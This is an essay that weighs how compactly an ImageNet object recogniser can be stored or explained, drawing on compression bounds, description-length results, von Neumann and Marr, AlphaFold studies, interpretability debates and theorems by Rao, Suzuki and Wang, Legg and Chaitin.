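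Li and colleagues found that a network with 199,210 weights had an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for handwritten digits, so it could be stored in 3.2 KB instead of 793 KB. Across twenty networks whose weight counts differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly all the extra weights were redundant. A convolutional network needed only 290 numbers for the same digits, because its design already allows for a pattern appearing anywhere in the picture. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a network had to memorise them, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000.

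ImageNet-1k was much harder. Li and colleagues got 55.5% accuracy from SqueezeNet with normal training, so the target was about 50%. With 500,000 adjustable numbers, the network reached only 34.34%. Each run took about a week on four graphics processors, and they could conclude only that the intrinsic dimension was above 500,000.

That figure isn't a minimum, because SqueezeNet reaches 57.5% accuracy with 421,098 weights after pruning. The random table P fixes in advance which combinations of weights can change, whereas pruning keeps the connections that proved useful in training. At 32 bits each, 500,000 numbers take 2 MB, so on ImageNet the random-table method produced a larger file than Deep Compression. Its recogniser was also much less accurate.

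### A recogniser in 46 kilobytes

The smallest published files come from researchers who wanted to prove something about errors on new photographs. There are few short files, so if one of them labels a million training photographs well, luck is an unlikely explanation. In its simplest form, for a file of ℓ bits and n training photographs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the file format was fixed beforehand:

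error on new photographs ≤ error on training photographs + √((ℓ·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For the compressed SqueezeNet, ℓ is about 3.8 million and n is 1.28 million. The square root is slightly more than 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. Zhou and colleagues used a tighter formula, which guarantees that SqueezeNet's error is below 98.6%. For their own compressed MobileNet, which they count as 350 KB after the allowance for irrelevant precision, it guarantees an error below 96.5%. Neither guarantee is useful to an engineer, who can test the network on new photographs. But the only way to improve the guarantee without losing accuracy is to find a shorter file, so researchers working on these guarantees have produced some very short ones.

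Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, combined the two approaches. They trained a network through a short list of numbers, z, as Li and colleagues had done, but used better random tables and rounded the numbers to a few learned values. Their ImageNet file took 46.3 KB, or about 47 bytes per category, which is roughly one line of text. The network's error was guaranteed to be below 93.5%.

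The guarantee allows an estimate of the network's accuracy. Running the tighter formula backwards from 46.3 KB and 93.5% gives an accuracy of about 27% on the training photographs. The same calculation on Zhou and colleagues' figures gives 65%, which matches what they measured. So this network is a poor recogniser, though far better than guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time.

Lotfi and colleagues also report a much better guarantee, an error of at most 40.9%, which *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites. This guarantee can't be used to judge how small a recogniser can be, because they started from a network already trained on half the photographs and did not count that network's bits. They think even their shortest files are unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit.

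### What the labels could have taught

Another upper bound comes from the training data. Picking one category out of a thousand takes log₂1000 ≈ 10 bits, so the labels of all 1.28 million training photographs take at most 1.6 MB. Someone who already had the photographs and the training code would need only these labels to rebuild any recogniser trained on them.

Much less is enough, because the labels are partly predictable. Suppose two people have the same photographs and training code, but only the first has the labels. She sends a few labels, and both people train identical networks on them. For the next photograph, she sends only a correction to the network's prediction. If the network gives the right label a probability p, the correction takes −log₂p bits, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten for one in a thousand. Both keep training as more labels arrive, so the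 second person ends up with all the labels and the trained network without receiving any weights. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Blier and Ollivier used this method to send the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits in 4,100 bits, about 500 bytes.

*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports a description length of 2.8 million bits (0.35 MB) for the ImageNet-1k labels, or 2.2 bits per label. The final network had 73.9% top-1 accuracy, and its weights would fill about 100 MB. The best earlier result, from 2020, was 0.60 MB, so better training methods removed over 40% of the apparent information in two years.

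Part of the 0.35 MB is needed to encode labels to which even the final network gives a low probability, such as odd or mistaken ones. The rest is needed because the network was still learning as it predicted the labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that, on average, this remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights for anyone who has the photographs. Their proof assumes a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly, and they tested the idea on small pictures in 10 and 100 categories, so the result may not apply exactly to Bornschein and colleagues' network.

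A larger problem is that this calculation leaves out the size of the photographs, which take up 193 GB before compression at AlexNet's input size. A recogniser on its own has to contain all the information it uses about how photographs look, and the 0.35 MB does not include that information. The 0.35 MB is an addition to the photographs, so it can't be compared directly with SqueezeNet's 0.47 MB, which works without them.

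### What the last points of accuracy cost

The table compares the files that work on their own. It also includes CoCa, the 2.1-billion-weight network that Google researchers described in 2022.

| Recogniser | Size in MB | Top-1 accuracy | Form of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT, from Lotfi and colleagues | 0.05 | about 27%, estimated, on training photographs | short list z, rounded |
| MobileNet, from Zhou and colleagues | 0.46 | 60%, before rounding | pruned and rounded |
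| SqueezeNet | 0.47 | 57.5% | pruned and rounded |
| MCUNet | at most 2 | 70.7% | rounded |
| STResNetMicro | 6 | 66.7% | 32 bits each |
| AlexNet, compressed | 6.9 | 57.2% | pruned and rounded |
| VGG-16, compressed | 11.3 | 68.8% | pruned and rounded |
| TinyViT | 84 | 84.8% | 32 bits each |
| AlexNet | 240 | 57.2% | 32 bits each |
| CoCa | 8,400 | 91.0% | 32 bits each |

File size alone predicts accuracy badly. AlexNet appears twice with the same accuracy, though its larger file is 35 times the size of the smaller. But among the most efficient entries, each extra percentage point of accuracy needs more storage than the one before. Going from MobileNet's 60% to MCUNet's 70.7% takes at most 0.15 MB per point. Going from MCUNet to TinyViT takes about 6 MB per point, and from TinyViT to CoCa over 1,300 MB.

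The comparison is unfair to the large networks, because nobody built them to be small. CoCa also writes captions, and some of its weights are there for that. Correcting for this changes the numbers a great deal but does not reverse the trend. If CoCa shrank 49-fold, as VGG-16 did, and TinyViT stayed at full size, each of the last six points of accuracy would still take about 14 MB. So with current methods, the last points probably do take the most memory. It is unknown whether this also holds for the shortest possible recognisers, because these sizes are only upper bounds, and subtracting one upper bound from another does not give a bound on the difference.

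Bornschein and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their more accurate networks generally had shorter total descriptions, even when they had more weights. A VGG-type network with 63.2% accuracy needed 0.46 MB to transmit the labels, while a 101-layer network with 71.8% accuracy needed 0.36 MB. The better network shortened the corrections by more than learning it added to the description. None of their networks passed 74%, though, so the results give little idea of how description length changes between 85% and 91%.

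## Why might no short explanation exist?

The half-megabyte recognisers are small, but nobody can read them. Someone who wanted an explanation would prefer an equally complete description in words, no longer than a book. Since 1948 several scientists have argued that such a description may not exist, for reasons that have little to do with how people make recognisers. Their arguments make it likely that a complete account of an accurate recogniser would be long, but give much weaker grounds for thinking that nobody could understand it.

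### A catalogue of triangles

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers, raised the problem in a lecture in Pasadena in September 1948. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a network of simple on-off neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann asked whether people can give such a description of everything they do, and used seeing a triangle as his example.

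A figure with three straight sides is easy to describe, but people also see triangles whose sides are curved or only partly drawn, and triangles that consist only of a shaded interior. Each addition makes the description longer, and von Neumann suspected that a complete catalogue would be "unavoidably indefinite at its boundaries". Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, and he would not guess whether describing that ability would take thousands of volumes or millions. He suggested that the simplest way to say what counts as a visual likeness may be to list the connections in the visual part of the brain. The principle behind a simple machine is shorter than its wiring diagram, but the reverse may be true of a very complicated machine.

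Von Neumann's suggestion is false if applied literally to AlexNet, because a file 1/500 the size does the same job equally well. But that smaller file is also a kind of wiring diagram, so the shortest description of the ability could still be a list of connections rather than anything a person would write. No experiment has ruled this out. Von Neumann offered the idea only as a possibility, and he still expected that understanding the nervous system would require a new logical theory.

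### Marr's two types of theory

Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the same idea to distinguish two kinds of problem. Some problems have a Type 1 theory, which states what is being computed and why, separately from the steps that compute it. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, has one mathematical definition. A computer can carry it out with a fast algorithm and an optical device can do it with light, and someone who knows the definition understands what both are for. Other problems have only a Type 2 theory. Many processes acting at once solve them, and the interaction of those processes "is its own simplest description". Marr regarded the two types as the ends of a spectrum.

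Marr found both types of theory in vision. One of his examples of a Type 1 theory was the generalised cones that ACRONYM used to model an airliner. He doubted that a Type 1 theory existed for separating an object from its background, a task Papert had put near the start of his summer plan. That task may be several smaller problems, each needing its own facts about how solid matter looks, and Marr wrote that "one just has to sort them out one by one".

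Marr saw no way to be certain that a problem lacks a compact theory, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A large, messy program can even hide the theory, by making the one decision that matters hard to find among hundreds of small administrative ones. Marr also warned against the opposite mistake, accepting a compact theory that is wrong. The vision researcher Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart only if the textures differ in certain simple statistics. The idea was elegant and fitted a lot of data, but Julesz later found textures that differ in those statistics and still look the same. Marr preferred his own untidy account, which used many separate grouping processes.

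### What happened to protein folding

Marr's main candidate for a Type 2 problem was predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the chain of amino acids that folds to form it. Many forces act on the chain as it moves. Only a few matter at any moment, but those few change, so a simplified theory that leaves some out will fail. In 1977 the most promising approach was to simulate all the forces in detail.

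Simulation did not solve protein folding. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein sciences next frontiers* explains that most proteins fold by the laws of physics alone, but that computers can simulate this only for the smallest ones. The folded shape is also only slightly more stable than the alternatives, so small errors in the forces matter a great deal. The biophysicist Ken Dill says in the article that if the forces are wrong, a bigger computer only produces wrong answers faster.

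In 2020 a trained neural network, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, solved the structure prediction problem for most single proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it computes the positions of a protein's atoms from the protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. In a blind contest on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped to judge the contest, call the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

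So far this fits Marr's guess. *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (Mehta, 2026) describes AlphaFold 2's 93 million weights as a compressed representation of folding that "no human has written down". According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), there is still no complete mechanistic explanation of why the network works so well. But the network's design does use theory. Its designers knew, for example, that the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third, and they built in steps that update the network's information about each pair of amino acids using a third one.

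Marr's comparison also leaves out a difference between folding and object recognition. Folding has a short description, because the laws of physics determine the final shape, but people lack a shortcut they could follow themselves. No law of physics determines which garments are ponchos, so an object recogniser may not have even an impractical short description.

### Go and balloons

Lillicrap and Kording state the argument in terms of compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short way to judge a position in the board game Go. Lillicrap and Kording think the useful rules of Go have a "heavy tail", which means that after learning any small number of them, a player would still have a lot to gain from the rest. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without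 success.

Part of their case that Go needs a long rule book is the number of possible games. If a reasonable game has 800 moves with 100 options each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, and a rule that excludes half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. This is weak evidence, because a huge number of cases can still be covered by a short rule. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and there is no limit to the number of possible positions, yet one rule about the binary digits of the heap sizes is enough for perfect play. The failure of the instruction books is better evidence, although it is also the kind that Marr said could never settle the matter. Like folding, Go also has a short description that nobody can use. Marr noted that exhaustive search would in principle solve chess, and the same is true of Go.

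Balloons are a better example for object recognition. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others or from a general law, so a person or a program has to store each one. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that people may have megabytes of such knowledge about objects. They conclude that most of the information in a working recogniser has to come from the world, and that it is "presumably hopeless to communicate a working model" of image recognition.

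The premise is convincing, but the conclusion is too strong. A recogniser needs only the facts that are visible in a photograph, so it doesn't need the song. More importantly, something can be incompressible and still be readable. A dictionary can't be reduced to a few principles, but a reader can look up "balloon" and understand the entry without reading the others. If knowledge about objects is like this, a complete account has to grow with the number of categories, but each part of it could still be clear. The compressed SqueezeNet is hard to read partly because it has no separate entry for each category.

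### Pedestrians and edge cases

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, put the argument more bluntly in a 2018 interview. If there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott quote him in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Hinton's remark is another argument from failure, though a fairly good one, because people did spend decades looking for such rules. But it counts only against simple rules, and the VISIONS team's troubles with houses suggest that the rules would be numerous and full of exceptions.

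Hendrycks and Hiscott write mainly about language models, whose weights can fill terabytes. They doubt that anyone could explain such a model in less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. The mismatch is far less extreme for object recognisers. A terabyte is a billion kilobytes, while the compressed SqueezeNet is about 470 kilobytes. A paragraph is also an odd limit, since people regularly learn subjects that fill textbooks.

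Their point about rare cases is harder to answer. A summary keeps the main pattern and drops the exceptions, which are often the dangerous ones. If a summary correctly predicted a network's label for 99% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, it would be wrong on the other 500, and someone who had only the summary could not tell which those were.

For a recent relabelling project, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) marked the validation photographs in which the object is really a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. Of the 31,448 photographs that showed only one category, 410 (1.3%) showed imitations. A network called EfficientNetV2 was right on 88.8% of the whole group but on only 79.0% of the imitations. Because imitations are so rare, an explanation that ignored them would lose hardly any accuracy overall, but it would miss one of the network's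 clearest weaknesses.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying networks from the top down, as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. But a high-level description is also a summary, so their objection to summaries applies to it. Their recommendation makes more sense for detecting and adjusting particular tendencies in a model than for predicting everything it will do.

### What counts as a canoe

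Volkov and colleagues encountered something very like von Neumann's catalogue when they trained seven people to relabel the validation photographs. They had expected to write reliable guidelines beforehand, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. A knitted cucumber got two labels, "cucumber" and "wool". At first the team asked for labels for every visible object, but the answers depended on how hard each person looked. They changed the instruction to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing, and they had to revise the category definitions repeatedly.

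By their count, about 12% of the official labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the thousand categories. A third of the photographs show more than one category. Russakovsky and colleagues' check had found far fewer errors, and earlier audits' estimates of the share of photographs with several valid labels ranged from 11% to 22%. Different definitions explain much of the disagreement. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) found that 57% of the validation photographs had been checked by more than one audit, but that the audits agreed on the labels for only 33%.

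Some of the categories overlap, and some contain photographs of the wrong thing. A "tiger cat" is officially a cat with a striped coat, which overlaps with the separate category for tabbies. The photographs under that label also include South American wild cats and actual tigers, although tigers have their own category. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories. "Sunglass" was supposed to mean a lens for starting fires, but the photographs show sunglasses, which have another category. Every "canoe" in the validation set is a kayak, and only one of the 50 "black-footed ferrets" is a black-footed ferret. The training set also contains pixel-for-pixel copies of 797 validation photographs under different labels. No program that works only from the pixels can give the official label for both copies.

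A recogniser with a high score must have learned some of these conventions. The most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, agreed with the official labels on 91.33% of the photographs that show at least one of the categories. It follows from their figures that EVA-02 gave the official label on at least 1,370 of the 4,150 photographs for which that label is wrong and a better one exists. Random guessing would match the official label on about four of them. Some of these cases must involve things that look alike to almost anyone. But correcting the labels raised the scores of language models that can read images, which depend less on ImageNet's labels, by 5 to 6 percentage points, and EVA-02's by only 0.05.

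These conventions make a complete explanation longer, but many would take only a line each, such as "canoe includes kayaks". Kisel and colleagues sort 151 troublesome categories into 48 groups, and notes on all of them might fill a few pages. Fuzzy boundaries would take more space, because how to treat toys, reflections and half-hidden objects has to be decided afresh for many categories. All of this difficulty is inherent in scoring well on ImageNet-1k, but not all of it is inherent in recognising objects, since a more carefully chosen list of categories would avoid some of it.

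### Accounts that leave things out

One reply to all these arguments is that a useful explanation doesn't have to be complete. A physicist can predict a great deal about a gas from its temperature and pressure, even though nobody can list the position and speed of every atom in it. Perhaps trained networks have a similar middle level of description.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this comparison holds for brains. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of past events, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of events going back to the animal's birth. Trained networks are somewhere in between. Neurons in AlexNet's first layer share filters, so 96 descriptions cover the whole layer. But the filters differ from one another, so an average over them would reveal little about what the network can recognise.

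Lillicrap and Kording also argue that no compact description could itself recognise objects if the world it has to deal with is not compact. This seems right, but physics does not meet this standard either, since nobody can reconstruct the exact state of a particular gas from its temperature. They accept that an incomplete model, of eye movements for example, could still be useful for prediction.

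Protein folding, Marr's own example, now provides some evidence for such partial accounts. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied three folding networks, one of them a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2. They copied the internal numbers a network had computed for one protein into its calculation for another, to see whether part of the second protein would take on the first one's shape. It did in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts. By copying at one stage at a time, they found that the early stages mostly record chemical properties, such as electric charge, for pairs of amino acids, and that the later stages work out distances.

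They then tested this account by changing the charges recorded inside the networks while leaving the protein's sequence alone. When they gave two neighbouring stretches of a protein opposite charges, all three networks folded some of these pairs into a hairpin. Giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart in one of the networks. This two-stage account covers only certain decisions about shape, and nobody could fold a protein with it, but it correctly predicts what some changes will do. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of labour in one of the same networks by another method, but still describes the route from sequence to shape as insufficiently understood.

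### Long accounts

The other reply accepts that the explanation will be long. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for this reply in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He points out that people long thought neural networks were impossible to read. Researchers then found neurons in vision networks that respond to cars or to wheels, and worked out how some of them connect. Anthropic's researchers later found more than 30 million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

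A list of 30 million features, at one line each and 50 lines to a page, would fill 600,000 pages. Amodei doesn't expect anyone to read it. He wants AI systems to label the features and researchers to use the results as doctors use an MRI scan, to look for particular problems. He would "bet strongly" that this will work reliably within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is to be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They are right, but a scan can find a tumour without doing that. The real disagreement is over whether such a search would find the rare cases that matter, and neither essay settles it.

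Von Neumann had "no doubt" that people can describe any particular piece of behaviour completely in words, if necessary at great length, and he thought that denying this would be a kind of mysticism. He doubted only that they could describe the whole of the behaviour this way. For a trained network, a complete account of any single label already exists as a list of multiplications and additions. Researchers lack a way to divide that list into parts that a person can understand and check one at a time.

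Lillicrap and Kording propose a demanding test of whether someone has found a short explanation. A good intermediate language for describing networks would let a programmer write a powerful recogniser directly, without training it. They had no such language in 2019, but they did not rule one out. They think a network trained on ImageNet should be far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers can run any experiment they like on it. They also mention the possibility that a future AI system will understand such a network but people never will.

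## What has been proved about the limits of explanation?

Von Neumann, Marr and Hinton argued from examples and failed attempts, which cannot establish that no short explanation exists. Other researchers have looked for theorems, but none of their theorems proves that an accurate object recogniser must have a long explanation. An argument from the 1970s implies that nobody will ever prove this, except for trivially small lengths. The most informative results about neural networks instead concern how long it can take to find a short explanation when one exists.

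### The complexity of a function

Most of these results use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A recogniser produces a function f, which gives a label f(x) to every possible input x. Fix a programming language, and write U(p, x) for the output of program p on input x. Then

K(f) = the smallest |p| for which U(p, x) = f(x) for every x

where |p| is the length of p in bits.

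Only 2^(k+1) − 1 programs have k bits or fewer, so at most that many functions have complexity k or less. This makes simple functions rare. For example, there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and 2^1,048,576 ways to label the whole set with 0s and 1s. Nearly all of these labellings need a program of about a million bits, which is about as long as a table of all the labels.

An exact description of AlexNet, whose minimum length is K(f), must give the network's label for every possible input x. Each input is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255, so there are about 10^362,507 possible inputs, nearly all of which look like coloured static. AlexNet's weights put an upper limit of about two billion bits on K(f). The compressed SqueezeNet is just as accurate and takes only 3.8 million bits, but it is not a shorter description of AlexNet, because the two networks make different mistakes.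 An exact description of AlexNet could therefore be very long even if a short program recognises objects equally well.

### Explanations simpler than the network

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a second function g that approximates the network f, and counts g as interpretable if K(g), the length of the shortest program that computes g, is below some threshold. Its "complexity gap theorem" is that if g is significantly simpler than f, the two must differ on at least one input. The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

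This is correct but adds almost nothing to the definition. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that does exactly what f does, so no shorter program does exactly that. The theorem also doesn't show how often g must be wrong. One wrong label, on one pattern of static out of 10^362,507, would satisfy it. Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone cannot support this, because a single wrong label on static is a negligible error.

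Rao also makes a stronger claim, that any g simpler than f has an average error above zero. The average error is the chance that g disagrees with f on an input picked at random, where some inputs may be likelier than others. The claim is true if every input has some chance of being picked, though the error may be tiny, but false if some inputs are never picked. The proof in the first version of the paper contains a mistake.

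The proof introduces a function f′ that matches f on the inputs that occur and gives some simple answer on all others. A simple explanation that was never wrong on the inputs that occur would make f′ simple. Rao argues that f would then have to be simpler than it is, because one could describe f by describing f′ and correcting it on the inputs that never occur. But the corrections can be as long as the whole description of f.

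A small example refutes the claim. Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, and suppose that only strings starting with 0 ever occur. The function f returns 0 for all of those. For each of the other 524,288 strings, it returns the result of a coin toss recorded in a table. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than 524,288 bits computes f. Yet the explanation "it always returns 0" is correct for every input that occurs.

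A trained recogniser may be similar. Training fits its weights to photographs, and the labels it gives to static are a by-product that may follow no pattern simpler than the weights. So a short account could be exactly right about photographs even if every account that also covered static was as long as the weight file. The theorem does not rule out such a short account, but nobody knows whether one exists for any real network.

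Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a gap of this kind in a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The program is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. It divides the image into sixteen blocks, each with one of four values. Simas asked how many blocks someone would have to see to know the program's answer. Eleven are enough for the 510 distinct images set aside for testing, but fifteen are needed to cover all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. An explanation that mentioned only eleven blocks would therefore hold for every test image but not for every possible image.

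Rao also argues that nobody can explain functions with random answers, even approximately. The theorem is that, for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers is almost certainly wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could list the answers for 60% of the inputs and give the more common answer for the rest. It would be wrong on at most 20% of the inputs and need only about 0.6 × 2ⁿ bits. The method of proof does work for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. But this has little to do with object recognisers, because if labels were random, training would not help a network to label a new photograph.

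The results about smooth functions look more relevant. A function is smooth here if its output changes by at most L times the change in the input. Rao describes such a function by laying a grid over the space of inputs and recording one value for each cell. For d input numbers and a permitted error of δ, this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d · log(L/δ) bits, which grows exponentially with d. With AlexNet's 150,528 input numbers, even two cells in each direction would make about 10^45,313 cells. But a grid is only one way to describe the function, and a wasteful one. AlexNet's weight file describes the same function in two billion bits.

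Rao's second formula doesn't show that the exponential growth is unavoidable, though Rao presents it as proof. Under the formula, an explanation of k bits has an error of at least about L/2^(k/d). Keeping the error to δ therefore takes at least about d·log₂(L/δ) bits, which grows only in proportion to d. The formula also can't hold for every smooth function, because a function that always gives the same answer has a very short exact description.

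### Counting the system's errors as well

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) argues that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the system is good at it, the explanation is completely faithful, and people can interpret the explanation. The paper proves a limit on the explanation's length. It doesn't define interpretability, and assumes only that an interpretable explanation has to be short.

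Their system gives each possible output y a probability Q(y|x) when the input is x. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can work out these probabilities from e to any precision. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it has x to work from. With all lengths in bits, the theorem is

−log₂Q(y|x) + |e| + 2·log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

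for every x and y, and therefore also on average. The first term, the log-perplexity, is large if the system gave the right output a low probability. The constant c does not depend on the system, the input or the output.

The proof resembles the method of sending ImageNet's labels to someone who already has the photographs. Someone who has x can read the explanation, compute the probabilities, and use a correction of about −log₂Q(y|x) bits to pick out y. Together, the explanation and the correction form a program that produces y from x, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The constant c, which is negative, accounts for the interpreter and the rest of the machinery.

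The theorem sets no minimum length for an explanation of how a single photograph is labelled. One label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so C(y|x) is never much more than that. In the proof, c subtracts three times the length of the interpreter, plus the lengths of several other programs. Any realistic interpreter is far longer than 10 bits, so the right-hand side is negative and the inequality holds however short the explanation is. Suzuki and Wang were thinking mainly of systems that write text or generate pictures, whose outputs are much longer.

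The theorem becomes more informative if x is a list of a million photographs and y is the list of their labels. The labels could carry up to 10 million bits, but they are partly predictable from the photographs, and nobody knows how predictable. Bornschein and colleagues needed 2.8 million bits for all 1.28 million training labels. That figure plus the length of their training code is an upper bound on C(y|x), and there is no useful lower bound. The size of any recogniser's file plus the size of the corrections for its errors is also an upper bound. Apart from the constant and the logarithmic term, C(y|x) is the smallest such total that any recogniser could achieve.

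A completely faithful explanation is itself a recogniser, because the interpreter can run it. So for object recognition, the theorem just means that no recogniser does better than the best one. We can't tell from it whether the best one takes up one kilobyte or a hundred.

Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real task. As evidence that language is complex enough for the theorem to matter, they point out that computers wrote poorly until large language models came along. This is an argument from failure, like Hinton's remark about pedestrians.

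The reader's prior knowledge is also hidden in the constant. The interpreter can be any fixed program, including one that contains a copy of SqueezeNet, in which case a completely faithful explanation of SqueezeNet would be one character long. Human readers also bring a lot of knowledge to an explanation. Someone who has seen many leopards may need only a word where someone who has never seen one would need a page. The theorem restricts explanations only for readers who initially know little compared with what the recogniser contains, and most people know a great deal about how objects look.

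Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading 238 words a minute, day and night, could read about four billion bits a year. At that rate, reading CoCa's weights would take nearly 17 years, AlexNet's about six months, and the compressed SqueezeNet file about eight hours. Memorising the SqueezeNet file would be harder, since the record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits, a sixteenth of the file.

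The theorem also covers explanations of a network's internal steps if the values of its neurons count as part of the output. AlexNet then has hundreds of thousands of output numbers for each photograph, so the limit could be substantial. But it would apply to explaining AlexNet's own way of recognising objects, which an equally accurate network need not share. Some of the explanation's length could therefore be difficulty added by AlexNet's method, beyond the difficulty of the task itself.

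Suzuki and Wang also explain why they didn't use a simpler measure, the complexity of the true probabilities. They start with a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another that needs a very long description. An exact account of the new probabilities has to include that description, but the original account leaves it out and predicts almost as well. They can make the exact account longer by any amount and the loss in prediction as small as they like. Their own theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, and they leave slightly unfaithful ones to future work.

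### Programs that could learn anything

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how simple a very general learning program could be. He defined a predictor as a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. A predictor has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. His main theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

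The proof takes any predictor and constructs a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess. The predictor is wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence, and the program is only slightly longer than the predictor. So every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that succeeds on all sequences up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least roughly n.

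Legg also proves that a program can learn to predict a complex sequence without being complex itself. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that is all zeros from some point on, however complex its beginning. Another short program learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. To guess the next digit after seeing n digits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for a limited time and follows the first one that matches the digits so far. This is far too slow to use, needing up to about 10⁶⁰ steps after a hundred digits. But it means that only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor.

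The theorem is also about programs that learn, not the object recognisers they produce. AlexNet's short training code turns photographs into 61 million weights. Legg's measure would count only the code, not the weights, because the predictor can reread everything it has seen before making each guess. A recogniser without its training photographs has to store whatever it needs from them, and the theorem implies nothing about how much that is.

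### Why nobody can prove that a recogniser is as small as possible

Legg also proves that mathematicians cannot identify the most powerful predictors, even though they exist. The proof follows one by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose theorem applies more directly to the size of a recogniser.

Chaitin's theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, such as the ones mathematicians normally use. For each such set, there is a number L such that nobody can prove from the axioms that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. But all except a finite number of objects do have a complexity above L, because only finitely many programs have length L or less.

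The argument uses a program that goes through all possible proofs, one after another, until it finds a proof that some object x has a complexity above L, and then prints x. The program contains the rules for checking proofs, which have a fixed length, and the number L, which takes only about log₂L bits. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. Printing x would then show that x has a complexity below L, which contradicts the proof. Consistent axioms therefore allow no such proof when L is this large.

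The same argument applies to accuracy. Suppose someone proved, for a particular collection of labelled photographs, that no program shorter than L bits gets 57% of the labels right. If L is large enough, a program shorter than L bits could search for such a proof, copy the photographs and labels out of it, and label each photograph by looking it up. It would get more than 57% right, which contradicts the proof. So nobody can prove that a recogniser needs more than a certain number of bits to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs.

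L depends on the axioms and the programming language. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices, the threshold in the theorem about predictors is around 1,000. If L is also around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that recognising a thousand kinds of object needs a program of even a few kilobytes. Marr saw no way to be certain that a problem has no compact theory. Chaitin's theorem confirms this for programs longer than L, since nobody can prove that a problem needs one that long.

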